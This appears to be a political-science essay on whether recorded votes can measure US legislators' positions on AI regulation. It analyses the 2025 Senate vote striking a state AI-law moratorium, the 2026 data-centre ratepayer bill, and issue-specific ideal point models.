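Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. She said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to Axios, he then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark that *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes from The Hill.

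The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m., during an all-night session on amendments to the package. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. By then the Senate had held at least 45 votes in the session, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Blackburn's amendment was the only measure to pass.

The official description of the amendment doesn't mention a moratorium. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives its purpose as "To strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence." A researcher who sorted votes by their descriptions could easily conclude that the 99 senators who voted for it opposed AI funding.

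### Consensus or collapsed deal

Cantwell saw the result as a consensus among senators that they "can't just run over" state laws that protect consumers. Cruz attributed the result to a failed negotiation. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* quotes his claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican state officials who had opposed him.

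The vote would not settle this dispute even if every senator had voted sincerely. Take the length of the moratorium as the scale. Senators chose between 10 years and 0, so the cutpoint was 5, and anyone whose ideal was shorter than five years would vote to strike. The compromise would have set five years against none, with a cutpoint of 2.5. A senator who wanted a four-year moratorium would therefore have voted to strike the ten-year version and for the five-year one. The 99 votes are compatible with 99 senators who wanted no moratorium at all, but also with a large majority for the compromise. (This leaves out the exemptions, which would probably have made the compromise more attractive.)

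Cruz's own vote doesn't fit the sincere model, because he had proposed ten years. It makes more sense if senators also care about how a vote looks. Suppose a senator gains *u* in policy terms if the amendment passes, and gains *b* from voting for it in public, whatever the result. If π is the chance that her vote decides the result, she votes yes when

πu + b > 0

For a supporter of the moratorium, u is negative, say −10. If b is only 0.1, she will still vote yes once π falls below 1%. By the time of the roll call, Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and offered to let the amendment through without a count, so a senator had little reason to think that one vote would matter. Even a small wish to avoid criticism from a governor or parents' groups would have been enough for a supporter to vote yes.

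The same reasoning suggests that Tillis's vote may reflect his preferences better than the other 99 senators' votes reflect theirs. He had announced two days earlier that he would not seek re-election, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". But he was talking about his retirement, not AI, and an analyst relying on this roll call alone would have to conclude that Tillis wanted the moratorium more than Cruz did.

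Cruz claimed that the compromise would have passed easily, but the vote would probably have been close. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, reports that four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had spoken out against the moratorium from the start. Republicans held 53 seats. If the other three held out and all the Democrats voted no, the compromise would have had 50 votes with Blackburn, and the Vice President could have broken the tie. Without her it would have had 49 and failed. On these assumptions her support was decisive, as Cruz implied. T_W, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thought that the five-year version might have passed narrowly. For it to pass easily, most of the other Republican objectors or some Democrats would have had to support it. Cantwell had already called the compromise "just another giveaway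 to tech companies".

A recorded vote on the compromise would have settled most of this. Without one, the best evidence would be the party leaders' private counts from 30 June. Senators' public statements between the deal's announcement and its collapse would also help, since senators may have adjusted later statements to fit the result. Later votes offer another test. Most of the Republicans who voted to strike should also oppose a shorter or narrower moratorium if the consensus was real, and support it if Cruz was right. The test works best on a bill that does little except block state laws, which rules out mixed bills such as the FRONTIER Act.

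On present evidence, the vote shows that almost no senator was willing to defend a ten-year moratorium in public that night, but not how many would have accepted a weaker one.

### An AI clause in a larger package

The House vote in May was much closer, but it is even harder to read as a vote on AI. Republicans voted 215 to 2 for the package, with one voting present, and all 212 Democrats who took part voted against it. A member has to weigh all the parts of a package together. If she values the tax measures at +6, the immigration measures at +3 and the moratorium at −2, the total is +7 and she votes yes. She would vote no only if she valued the moratorium below −9.

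Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said after voting for the package that she had been unaware of the clause, and later said that she would not approve a final bill that contained it. *After muscling their bill through House, some Republicans have regrets*, an article posted by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, also describes Mike Flood of Nebraska, who had missed a clause limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt. Both members had a reason to say they hadn't known about the clauses once those drew criticism. But even if Greene did know, her vote is hard for an analyst to interpret, because it is recorded as a vote for a moratorium that she says she opposes.

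The House voted on the package again on 3 July, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now* gives the result as 218 to 214, with all Democrats and two Republicans against. The no votes therefore came from 212 Democrats and two Republicans, the same numbers as in May. The Senate had also changed other parts of the bill, so comparing the two votes can't isolate the moratorium's effect, but the totals show no sign that it gained or lost the package any votes.

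Less than six weeks after the May vote, Senate Republicans voted 52 to 1 to remove the clause that would have blocked state AI laws. But an analyst who coded the May vote as an AI vote would conclude that Republicans wanted to block those laws and Democrats did not.

### Near-unanimous votes

In April 2025, the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on sexual images published without consent, by 409 votes to 2. The vote was on a single bill, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that most members preferred it to doing nothing. But the vote doesn't show how much more regulation they would support, because members who see the law as a narrow exception to a hands-off policy voted the same way as those who see it as a first step toward much broader rules.

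As with other lopsided votes, an analyst learns little about most members. Suppose their positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and nobody votes by mistake. If 2 of 411 members vote no, the cutpoint is about 2.6 units below the average. Learning that a member voted yes, which puts her above that point, reduces the standard deviation of her possible positions from 1 to 0.98. If the vote split evenly, with the cutpoint at the average, the standard deviation would fall to 0.60.

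An analyst can learn more from the no votes, but only two members cast them, and their reasons could have little to do with AI. A member might vote against a bill of this kind because of concerns about free speech or federal criminal law.

The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, so the record of its passage lists no individual votes. Near-unanimity still helps forecast whether the chamber will pass a similar bill, but it is much less useful for identifying which legislators would support a more demanding one.

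### Voting no because a bill does too little

On 16 September 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centres and other very large electricity customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Regulators would have to begin this review within a year of enactment and finish it within two, but they could decide to change nothing.

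Two weeks later, Senate Democrats blocked the bill. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) gives the vote as 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed for cloture on a motion to take it up. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats who voted yes: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Republicans held 53 seats, so all of them must have voted yes too.

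Democrats said the bill was too weak. Chuck Schumer, their leader, called it "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centres cover their own costs by law. The Democrats' alternative, the GRID Savings Act, would require large data centres to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. John Thune, the Republican leader, called the House bill "common sense" and said Democrats had blocked it to deny Republicans a win in an election year.

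There is evidence for both Thune's explanation and Schumer's. KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reports that Republicans brought up the bill at the request of Jon Husted, an Ohio senator who was trailing in his re-election race. Goddard's *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (2026) quotes Punchbowl News, which thought Democrats had to choose between looking bad and handing Husted a victory on the main issue of his campaign. In June, the Associated Press' *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach* (2026) described a wider Democratic effort to counter President Trump by blocking bills. But Republicans also had electoral reasons to hold the vote. Schumer said they were putting up a bill they knew would fail, and Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted's Campaign* (2026) dismissed the bill as little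 more than a press release to state regulators.

An analyst who assumed that a yes vote meant support for more regulation would misclassify all but four Senate Democrats. An item-response model could avoid this by giving the vote a negative discrimination parameter, but only if it was already clear from other votes which party was at the pro-regulation end. The vote does not fit the ends-against-the-middle pattern described earlier, because only one end voted no.

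A no can be consistent with wanting strict rules even if elections play no part. Suppose that the status quo is 0, the House bill is at 0.1, a mandatory bill would be at 0.7, and a senator's ideal point is 0.8. If she had to choose between 0.1 and 0, she would vote for the bill. But suppose that she expects it to end the debate, while blocking it gives a chance q of getting the mandatory bill later. Passing the bill leaves policy 0.7 from her ideal. Blocking it leaves an average distance of

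0.1q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.7q

which is smaller than 0.7 whenever q is above one in seven. A senator with an ideal point of 0.3 would find the mandatory bill too strict. Her distance would be 0.2 if the House bill passed and at least 0.3 if it failed, so she would vote yes.

The Senate vote is hard to explain by ideology alone, because almost all House Democrats had voted for the same text two weeks earlier. Nobody has suggested that they care less about electricity bills than Senate Democrats do, but the two groups faced different circumstances. In the Senate, the 60-vote rule let Democrats hold out for their own bill, and a yes vote would have helped Husted. House members were about to leave Washington to campaign, and a no vote could have been hard to justify to voters.

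### Which votes divided members

The table compares these five votes. The last column counts members who voted differently from most of their party, with the Senate's independents included among the Democrats.

| Vote | Result | Members who broke with their party |
|---|---|---|
| House: TAKE IT DOWN Act, April 2025 | 409–2 | 2 |
| House: budget package including the moratorium, May 2025 | 215–214, 1 present | 2, plus 1 present |
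| Senate: striking the moratorium, July 2025 | 99–1 | 1 |
| House: Ratepayer Protection Act, September 2026 | 417–3 | 3 |
| Senate: cloture on taking up the Ratepayer Protection Act, September 2026 | 57–43 | 4 |

Only the budget package and the cloture vote divided members at all evenly, and both did so almost entirely by party. Of the 1,460 yes and no votes in the table, 12 went against the majority of the member's party. An analyst who knew only how each party leaned on each question would therefore predict 99.2% of the votes correctly. So these votes reveal very little about which Republicans are more open to AI regulation than others, which is often what advocates and companies want to know.

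Congress has held other votes that touch on AI, such as the House vote on the KIDS Act in June 2026. Chatbots were only one part of that package, so the vote has the same bundling problem.

### Which questions get a recorded vote

Legislators choose which votes to record by name, and they may have reasons to record some and not others. The recorded votes are therefore not typical of all the questions legislators face, which causes an error called *selection bias*. In Congress, a recorded vote normally needs the support of one-fifth of the members present. If Blackburn had accepted Cruz's suggestion of a voice vote, the Senate would still have removed the moratorium, but the best-known roll call on AI would not exist.

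Most senators' positions on the data centre bill also went unrecorded. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that on 17 September Husted asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, which took a voluntary approach. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, objected and asked for consent to pass his own mandatory bill, but Bernie Moreno, a Republican, objected to that. Both bills were blocked that afternoon, and only the senators who spoke put their positions on record. A roll call on the mandatory bill would have been more useful than one on the voluntary bill, because it would have shown which Republicans were willing to impose costs on data centres.

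In *Off the Record* (2006), Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues studied whether roll calls in the European Parliament were a biased sample of all votes, using data that also appear in *A Second Look at Legislative Behavior in the European Parliament* (2004). At the time, a party group or 32 members could demand a roll call. Otherwise, members voted by voice, by a show of hands or by a machine that recorded only the totals. The researchers went through the minutes of every full session from July 1999 to July 2000 and noted how each vote was taken, the type of motion, the responsible committee and who had requested any roll call. If roll calls were a random sample, they should have had roughly the same mix of motions and committees as all votes.

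Roll calls were concentrated on non-binding resolutions, which accounted for 48% of the 4,668 votes but 87% of the 1,297 roll calls. At the stages where Parliament could directly change or veto a law, there were 646 votes and only five roll calls. The use of roll calls varied just as much by subject. Texts from the environment committee produced 767 votes and six roll calls, while those from the constitutional affairs committee produced 371 votes and 358 roll calls. The Greens, with 45 of 626 seats, requested 27% of the roll calls on amendments.

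Hix, Noury and Roland had defended using roll calls partly on the grounds that they probably covered the most important decisions and that no party group requested a disproportionate number. The counts contradict both points, at least for that year. They cannot show whether members voted differently when their names were not recorded, because the minutes do not list individual votes in those cases. Switzerland's lower house offers a rare chance to check, because its voting machines stored individual votes that members did not expect to be published. A study cited in *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) found that parties there were less united on the votes that members expected to stay private.

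Ainsley and colleagues looked at the rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 72% of them, members normally decide most business without a roll call, and only 18 chambers use roll calls for everything. In the 15 chambers where the researchers could calculate the share, roll calls made up an average of 12% of votes. Even in the five chambers where a single member could request a roll call, the average was less than 1%.

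The researchers then tested how much this matters in a simulation, where they could know every legislator's true position and every unrecorded vote. Each simulated chamber has 100 members in two parties and considers up to 1,000 proposals at random points on a scale. Members always vote for the option nearer their own position. Any member can request a roll call, which carries a small penalty, and does so when it would make her party look sufficiently more united than the other. If 90% of the proposing party votes for a motion and 60% of the other party votes against it, the proposing party's advantage is 30 percentage points. In the standard version, members request a roll call when their party's advantage is at least 10 points.

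Roll calls in the simulation caused several errors, even though no member ever changed a vote because it was recorded:

- Many moderates received identical scores, because votes that split the moderates rarely gave either party enough of an advantage to justify a roll call. When 64% of votes were roll calls, about 10% of members were still tied at the median, compared with 3% when the researchers used all votes.
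- Party unity on roll calls differed from unity on the other votes by about 8 percentage points on average. It could be either higher or lower, so an analyst could not apply a standard correction.
- In a version with two dimensions, where about 11% of votes were roll calls, the estimates missed the second dimension in 5 or 10 of 25 chambers, depending on the test used. With all votes, they missed it in at most one.

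Collecting more roll calls did not solve these problems if the share of votes that were recorded stayed the same.

The simulation probably overstates some of the errors for Congress, because simulated members never vote at random and some randomness helps to separate moderates, as in the dispute over party pressure. Poole and Rosenthal, who developed NOMINATE, called the selection argument "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" for Congress because its roll calls cover a wide range of questions. That is a reasonable defence of scores based on a thousand votes, but it is much weaker for AI, where there are few votes and the same few people often choose the questions.

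Parties also request roll calls for reasons other than looking united. In the data centre vote, all 53 Republicans voted yes and 43 of 47 Democrats voted no, so Republicans were less than 9 points more united. That gap was too small to trigger a roll call request under the simulation's standard rule. Republican leaders held the vote anyway, and the likely benefit was being able to say that Democrats had voted against lower electricity bills. Democrats had used the same tactic in 2025. The day before the 99–1 vote, Schumer promised to force one amendment after another "to put Republicans on the record", according to CFO Dive.

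Still, the fate of the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, a five-year moratorium with exemptions, fits the simulation well. Cruz withdrew it before a vote. A roll call could have separated Republicans who wanted to protect state laws from those who only thought ten years was too long, but it could also have embarrassed the party by showing that it was divided.

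## Whether AI regulation needs a scale of its own

Analysts can't rank legislators on AI using only Congress's recorded AI votes, which are too few and too partisan. But they already have a precise left-right score for almost every member, based on hundreds of votes on other subjects. If that score also shows where a member stands on AI, a separate AI scale is unnecessary and the shortage of AI votes matters little.

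The party split on individual bills is a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose one AI bill wins every Democrat and no Republicans, and another wins every Democrat and half the Republicans. One scale can explain both results if the second bill's cutpoint lies further to the right. It allows for members who support both bills, members who oppose both, and members who support only the more popular one. If a sizeable group supports only the less popular bill, no single order of legislators fits both votes, and at least one of them doesn't follow the left-right scale. (A few such members could just be noise.)

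### State votes from 2019 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, tested how well party and ideology predict votes on AI. Among 181 state AI bills listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures, 27 of which became law, they found 32 roll calls on final passage from 2019 to 2022, with over 1,700 individual votes.

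They first used an index of party unity to compare how differently Democrats and Republicans voted on AI and on other subjects. AI votes were less partisan than the average roll call at first, but more partisan by the final year. The researchers offer no strong theory of why. With about eight AI roll calls a year, a few contentious bills could have produced much of the trend. (Read literally, the formula in the article's footnote gives a perfect party-line vote a score of zero, because it compares how united the parties were and ignores which way they voted. This is presumably a misprint.)

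Two coders then read each bill and sorted it into one of two groups. The first, consumer protection, was for bills that aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or illegal discrimination, or to use AI to promote equal opportunity. It included a Colorado bill on how government agencies use facial recognition. Many bills in the second group were about economic development, and the group included a Utah bill to set up AI projects between universities and companies.

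The researchers predicted each legislator's vote from party, ideology and other facts, such as the state's unemployment rate and whether the legislator sat on the committee responsible for the bill. They measured ideology with the Shor-McCarty score, which puts legislators from different states on one left-right scale.

On consumer-protection bills, a Democrat had a predicted 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. The predicted chance of a yes vote also fell by roughly 20 percentage points from the most liberal legislators to the most conservative. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect.

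The left-right scale therefore correctly predicted the direction of the party difference on one type of bill, but the typical Republican still voted yes. In a chamber divided equally between the parties, these probabilities imply that Republicans would cast about 99% of the no votes and 46% of the yes votes. Yes is the best guess for members of both parties, so knowing a legislator's party would not correct any predictions, and the proportional reduction in error from party alone would be zero.

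The 84% also averages quite different bills. Republicans would reach the same figure if each had an 84% chance of supporting every bill, or if they all supported 84% of the bills and opposed the rest. The data include only bills that reached a final vote, which usually pass. Republican leaders had little reason to schedule votes on bills that their members strongly disliked, so the study probably understates how far apart the parties were.

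Parinandi and colleagues use existing ideology scores to predict AI votes and do not estimate anyone's position on AI. They can show that conservatives supported some AI bills less often than liberals did, but not which conservatives want more AI regulation than their general record suggests. That would take many AI votes from each legislator. The 32 roll calls are spread over several states and average about 53 votes each, so most legislators in the data probably voted on only a few AI bills.

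In Grossmann's *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast interview, Parinandi called the study "already dated" because the data end in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Parinandi also said that politicians in both parties were competing for AI investment and that Democrats were becoming more hesitant to regulate the industry. The other guest, Heonuk Ha, found in a study of AI bills in Congress that Democrats were more active than Republicans and more positive about promoting AI. A legislator on the left is therefore not necessarily hostile to AI, even if she is more likely to support consumer protection.

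### What state legislators told researchers

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked state legislators directly for their views. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. People interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and staff could answer for a legislator.

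The parties agreed on some questions and were far apart on others:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: AI recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
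| Risks outweigh benefits: AI in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

65% of legislators preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. So legislators mostly agreed that AI was a problem, but disagreed about how far the government should go to address it.

The researchers also used *principal component analysis*, a method for finding answers that tend to vary together. If legislators who want regulation soon also tend to put ethics before innovation, one score can summarise both answers. The analysis covered 12 questions and the 91 legislators who answered all of them. The main component accounted for 53.9% of the variation and separated legislators who stressed innovation from those who stressed ethics and regulation. Party had little to do with this component and mattered mainly in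 the second, which accounted for 21%.

This is the most direct evidence that AI attitudes have a scale of their own, but the choice of questions weakens it. Several of the questions were very similar. Legislators were asked whether it was too soon to regulate AI, whether regulation was necessary or would stifle innovation, and whether AI's benefits or its ethical risks mattered more. Questions this similar tend to produce one large component whatever else legislators disagree about. The researchers also left out the questions on particular uses of AI, because the answers were strongly correlated with general support for the technology. But those questions covered policing and autonomous weapons, on which the parties were furthest apart, so including them would probably have made party more prominent.

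Answering a survey also has few consequences for a legislator. One who tells researchers that regulation is urgent may still vote with her party when a bill imposes costs on businesses in her district. The survey suggests that legislators' general attitudes to AI did not divide along party lines in early 2022, but their votes still could.

### When AI bills turn partisan

Jacobson and colleagues studied the hearings, debates and votes behind five laws in three states to see how legislators behaved when they had to vote. They identified four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which groups take part, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to.

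In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed rules for algorithms that assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and it narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept one giving the public access to information about how the algorithms worked. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

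Illinois moved the other way. In 2019, members of both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

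Colorado is the most useful case because many of the same legislators voted on two AI bills a year apart. In 2021, they split along party lines over a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. In 2022, some Republicans, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, voted for a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed it.

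This doesn't yet show that AI needs its own scale. The Republicans who switched might have been the party's most moderate, in which case the facial recognition bill had a cutpoint further to the right. If they came from the party's libertarian wing and the moderates voted no, a left-right scale would not explain the vote. Jacobson and colleagues do not place the switchers on a left-right scale, so their account fits either explanation.

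The cases also make it hard to tell which of the four triggers matters most, because several were present at once. The Colorado insurance bill raised the issue of racial discrimination, imposed duties on companies and set insurers against civil rights groups. Support for an AI bill also does not always come from concern about AI. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, played a central part in drafting the Idaho bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the algorithms could have made such releases more common.

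All five bills became law, so the study leaves out any that partisan conflict killed, but it still gives good reason to expect AI votes to differ in how closely they follow the left-right scale. A sponsor can change how closely votes on a bill follow that scale by replacing a ban on biased algorithms with a duty to disclose how they work. Scores based on votes over disclosure might then poorly predict how legislators would vote on a ban. The researchers expect fewer bipartisan AI laws as lobbying becomes better organised and bills more demanding.

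### Models that let positions vary by issue

The simplest way to measure positions on AI is to apply an item-response model to the AI votes alone. Shin (2024), in *Measuring Issue Specific Ideal Points from Roll Call Votes*, notes that this discards useful information and makes positions on different issues hard to compare. The estimates are also very uncertain, as the earlier example with five ideal votes showed. Several models therefore use all the votes but let a legislator's position vary by subject.

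#### A general score with adjustments

In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei start with a legislator's general position and add an adjustment for each issue. For a bill on which AI is the only issue with an adjustment, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x + θz − c)))

As before, β is the discrimination and c is the cutpoint. The legislator's general position is x, her AI adjustment is z, and θ is the share of the bill that concerns AI. Suppose higher numbers are more conservative, and a senator has a general position of 0.8 and an AI adjustment of −0.6. She votes as if her position were 0.2 on a bill entirely about AI, and 0.5 on a bill half about AI.

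The model needs the text of the bills as well as the votes. Gerrish and Blei estimated each bill's mix of subjects from its words, using subject labels that the Congressional Research Service gives to bills. Of 5,861 labels, they kept the 74 that applied to at least 25 bills in their data from 1999 to 2010. The few AI bills with roll calls described earlier would fall well short of 25. An analyst could lower the threshold or put AI under a broader label such as communications, but the adjustment for a broader label would mostly reflect votes on other subjects.

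The model estimates a legislator's general position from all her votes. Her adjustment for each issue has a prior centred on zero, so her estimated position on an issue stays close to her general position unless the votes on that issue are evidence of a difference.

Gerrish and Blei tested the model by repeatedly hiding a sixth of the votes and predicting them from the rest. For the Senate of 2009–10, the standard model gave the votes that senators actually cast an average probability of 83.4% (a geometric average, which penalises confident mistakes). Issue adjustments raised this to 83.5%. Shuffling the subjects among the bills lowered it to 83.0%, so the subjects did contain some information. But the gain over the standard model was tiny, and in the House the adjustments helped most on procedural votes, where members tend to follow their party.

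The adjustments were more useful for a few unusual members. For Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, they raised the share of votes that the model classified correctly from 83.8% to 87.9%, though the model had been fitted to these same votes. It might be worth finding legislators whose votes on AI are similarly unusual, even if adjustments barely improved predictions for the whole chamber.

The issue adjustments needed a strong pull toward zero. In the House of 2005–06, the model with adjustments gave the hidden votes an average probability of 88.9%, compared with 88.8% for the standard model. With a pull one-tenth as strong, the figure fell to 87.0% because the adjustments fit chance patterns in the votes used to fit the model. This happened even though every issue had at least 25 bills over the whole period.

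#### A separate position on every topic

In *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes*, Lauderdale and Clark (2014) give each voter a separate position on every topic. They studied 4,321 non-unanimous decisions of the US Supreme Court from 1949 to 2006 and used the text of the opinions to estimate the mix of topics in each case. If a case is 35% about one topic and 65% about another, a justice's position on the case is the average of her positions on the two topics, weighted in those proportions.

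The model uses a prior under which a justice's positions on different topics are positively correlated, and it estimates the strength of this correlation from the votes. A justice who has voted on only a few patent cases will therefore get a patent position close to her average on other topics, unless those few votes are very informative.

Lauderdale and Clark used 24 topics, or about 180 decisions per topic. They warn that with too many topics, each has too few votes to reveal much about preferences. An AI topic in Congress would have too few votes from the start.

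Two of their assumptions also fit AI legislation badly. The first is that the amount of text about a topic shows how much that topic matters to the vote. By that measure, the moratorium in the 2025 budget package would have had almost no weight, because it was a short part of a huge bill. The second is that the same mixture of topics applies to every voter, with liberals on all topics pulling in one direction and conservatives in the other.

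The FRONTIER Act, which combines federal duties with preemption, shows why the second assumption is a problem. Suppose one scale measures how strict members want federal duties to be, and another measures how much they want states to regulate AI. The bill's strongest supporters might be high on the first scale and low on the second. The model rules out this coalition because it can represent the bill only as a move toward more regulation or toward less, not as a trade of less state regulation for stricter federal duties.

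#### An axis for each issue

Shin combines roll-call votes with issue labels that the analyst supplies, so the model doesn't have to infer a bill's subject from its text. For each issue, the model estimates an *axis*, a direction through a space that can have several dimensions. A legislator's position on the issue is how far along the axis she lies.

For example, suppose votes on all subjects place a senator at 0.8 on a first dimension and −0.5 on a second. If the AI axis runs along the first dimension, her AI position is 0.8. If it is turned 60 degrees toward the second, her position is

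0.8 × cos 60° − 0.5 × sin 60° ≈ −0.03

and she goes from clearly conservative to almost exactly in the centre.

This approach suits a small number of AI votes because, in two dimensions, they have to determine only one angle for the whole chamber. Adjusting each senator's position separately would mean estimating 100 numbers. But the senators' places on the map come almost entirely from other subjects, so two senators with the same general record will get nearly the same AI position, even if one cares about AI risk and the other doesn't. If the disagreement over AI is new and unrelated to older ones, the axis can't reveal it.

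*Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (Lee, Kim and Jin, 2026) uses a related approach for South Korea's National Assembly of 2004–08. It first places legislators and bills on one map using all the votes, then measures how close each legislator is to bills on a given subject. The second step cannot change the map, so a few AI bills could not move anyone on it. The parties were far apart on taxation but much closer on the armed forces and veterans.

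Lee and colleagues also found that the general score can be unreliable in a legislature with many parties. On one dimension, NOMINATE put the small Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the much larger Uri Party near the centre, while the standard Bayesian model put the Uri Party furthest left and moved the Democratic Labor Party to the right. Analysts of a multi-party body such as the European Parliament might therefore need more than one dimension before they consider AI.

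### Why a few AI votes return the general score

Models with a prior on each legislator's issue position, such as those of Gerrish and Blei and of Lauderdale and Clark, face a common problem when an issue has few votes. Suppose the analyst knows a legislator's general score precisely and assumes that her AI position is probably close to it. If both the prior and the evidence from the AI votes are roughly normal, her estimated AI position is

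general score + w × (position suggested by the AI votes alone − general score)

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and shows how much the AI votes count:

w = I / (I + 1/τ²)

Here *I* is the precision that the AI votes provide, and τ is the standard deviation of legislators' AI positions around their general scores. A small τ means the analyst expects AI positions to follow the left-right scale closely. Statisticians call the pull toward the general score *shrinkage*.

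Suppose τ is 0.5, so that 1/τ² is 4. As explained earlier, a vote with a discrimination of 2 adds a precision of 1 if the legislator was equally likely to vote yes or no, but only about 0.04 if she was 99% likely to vote yes. The weight on the AI votes is then:

| Number of AI votes | Legislator equally likely to vote yes or no | Legislator 99% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5% |
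| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 100 | 96% | 50% |

A conservative senator might have a general score of 1.0 while her AI votes alone suggest a position of −0.5. Her estimated AI position would be about 0.17 if she cast five votes that could have gone either way, but about 0.93 if all five were almost certain in advance. In the second case, the standard deviation of the estimate would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49. A table of scores based on such predictable votes would mostly repeat senators' left-right scores, though it would appear to show their positions on AI.

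Most members' votes on AI in Congress have been easy to predict. The real weights would probably be even lower than those in the right-hand column, because the calculation treats each AI vote's cutpoint and discrimination as known.

Gerrish and Blei's prior is more sharply peaked at zero than a normal curve. In the simplest way of fitting their model, an adjustment stays at exactly zero unless the votes are surprising enough to overcome a fixed penalty. With their recommended penalty of 1, a vote with a discrimination of 2 on a bill entirely about AI contributes

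2 × (1 − probability of the vote she cast)

and contributions in opposite directions cancel out. A senator who votes yes when the model expected a yes with 99% probability contributes only 0.02. She could cast 50 such votes without her adjustment moving from zero. A single yes from a senator with a predicted chance of 20% contributes 1.6, which is enough to move hers. (Gerrish and Blei themselves used a method that gives adjustments near zero instead of exactly zero.)

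A single surprising vote on an AI bill may not reflect a stable position on AI. The senator might have been returning a favour to the sponsor or responding to a company in her state. The model uses only the bill's AI label, so it attributes part of the surprise to AI and would then predict that she will break with her party again on the next AI bill.

The weight on the AI votes also depends on τ. With five votes that could have gone either way, it is 83% if τ is 1 and 17% if τ is 0.2. A model can estimate τ when there are many votes, but with only a few, the analyst's assumption largely determines the result. An analyst who assumes that AI positions follow the left-right scale will get estimates that follow it, so a high correlation between these estimates and left-right scores is not evidence that AI has become a partisan issue.

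A single AI label would also average out differences like the one between Ted Cruz's positions on child safety and preemption. Separate labels would avoid this, but each would have even fewer votes.

### Testing for a separate scale

A better test is whether the same members repeatedly depart from their expected votes on AI. Suppose 50 Republicans with similar left-right scores vote on two AI bills, and 10 of them break with the party each time. If the two sets of rebels are unrelated, about two members should appear in both, since 10 × 10 / 50 = 2. If eight do, those members probably share something that left-right scores don't measure. The comparison should be among members with similar scores because moderates break with their party more often on every subject.

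The analyst can then hide some of the AI votes and check whether adjusting the general score using the remaining AI votes predicts the hidden ones better. Any improvement might come only from the model's added flexibility. To help rule this out, the analyst can shuffle the AI labels among bills, as Gerrish and Blei did with their subjects, and repeat the test. If AI has its own scale, adjustments based on the correct labels should predict the hidden votes better than those based on shuffled labels.

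Congress has not yet held enough votes for this test. In the two roll calls described earlier, so few senators broke with their party that the expected overlap between the two groups of defectors was close to zero. The test needs several votes on similar AI questions in the same chamber, with a fair number of members breaking with their party on each.

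## What cosponsorship adds

Congress has voted on few AI bills, but every bill introduced has a public list of cosponsors, even if it never leaves committee. This makes the lists attractive to analysts of AI policy. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of bills on the industry in the dozens by September 2026. Senators have been able to cosponsor bills since the mid-1930s and House members since the late 1960s, according to Campbell's *Cosponsoring Legislation In the U.S. Congress*. *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) drew on more than 2.4 million cosponsorship decisions on 147,669 bills.

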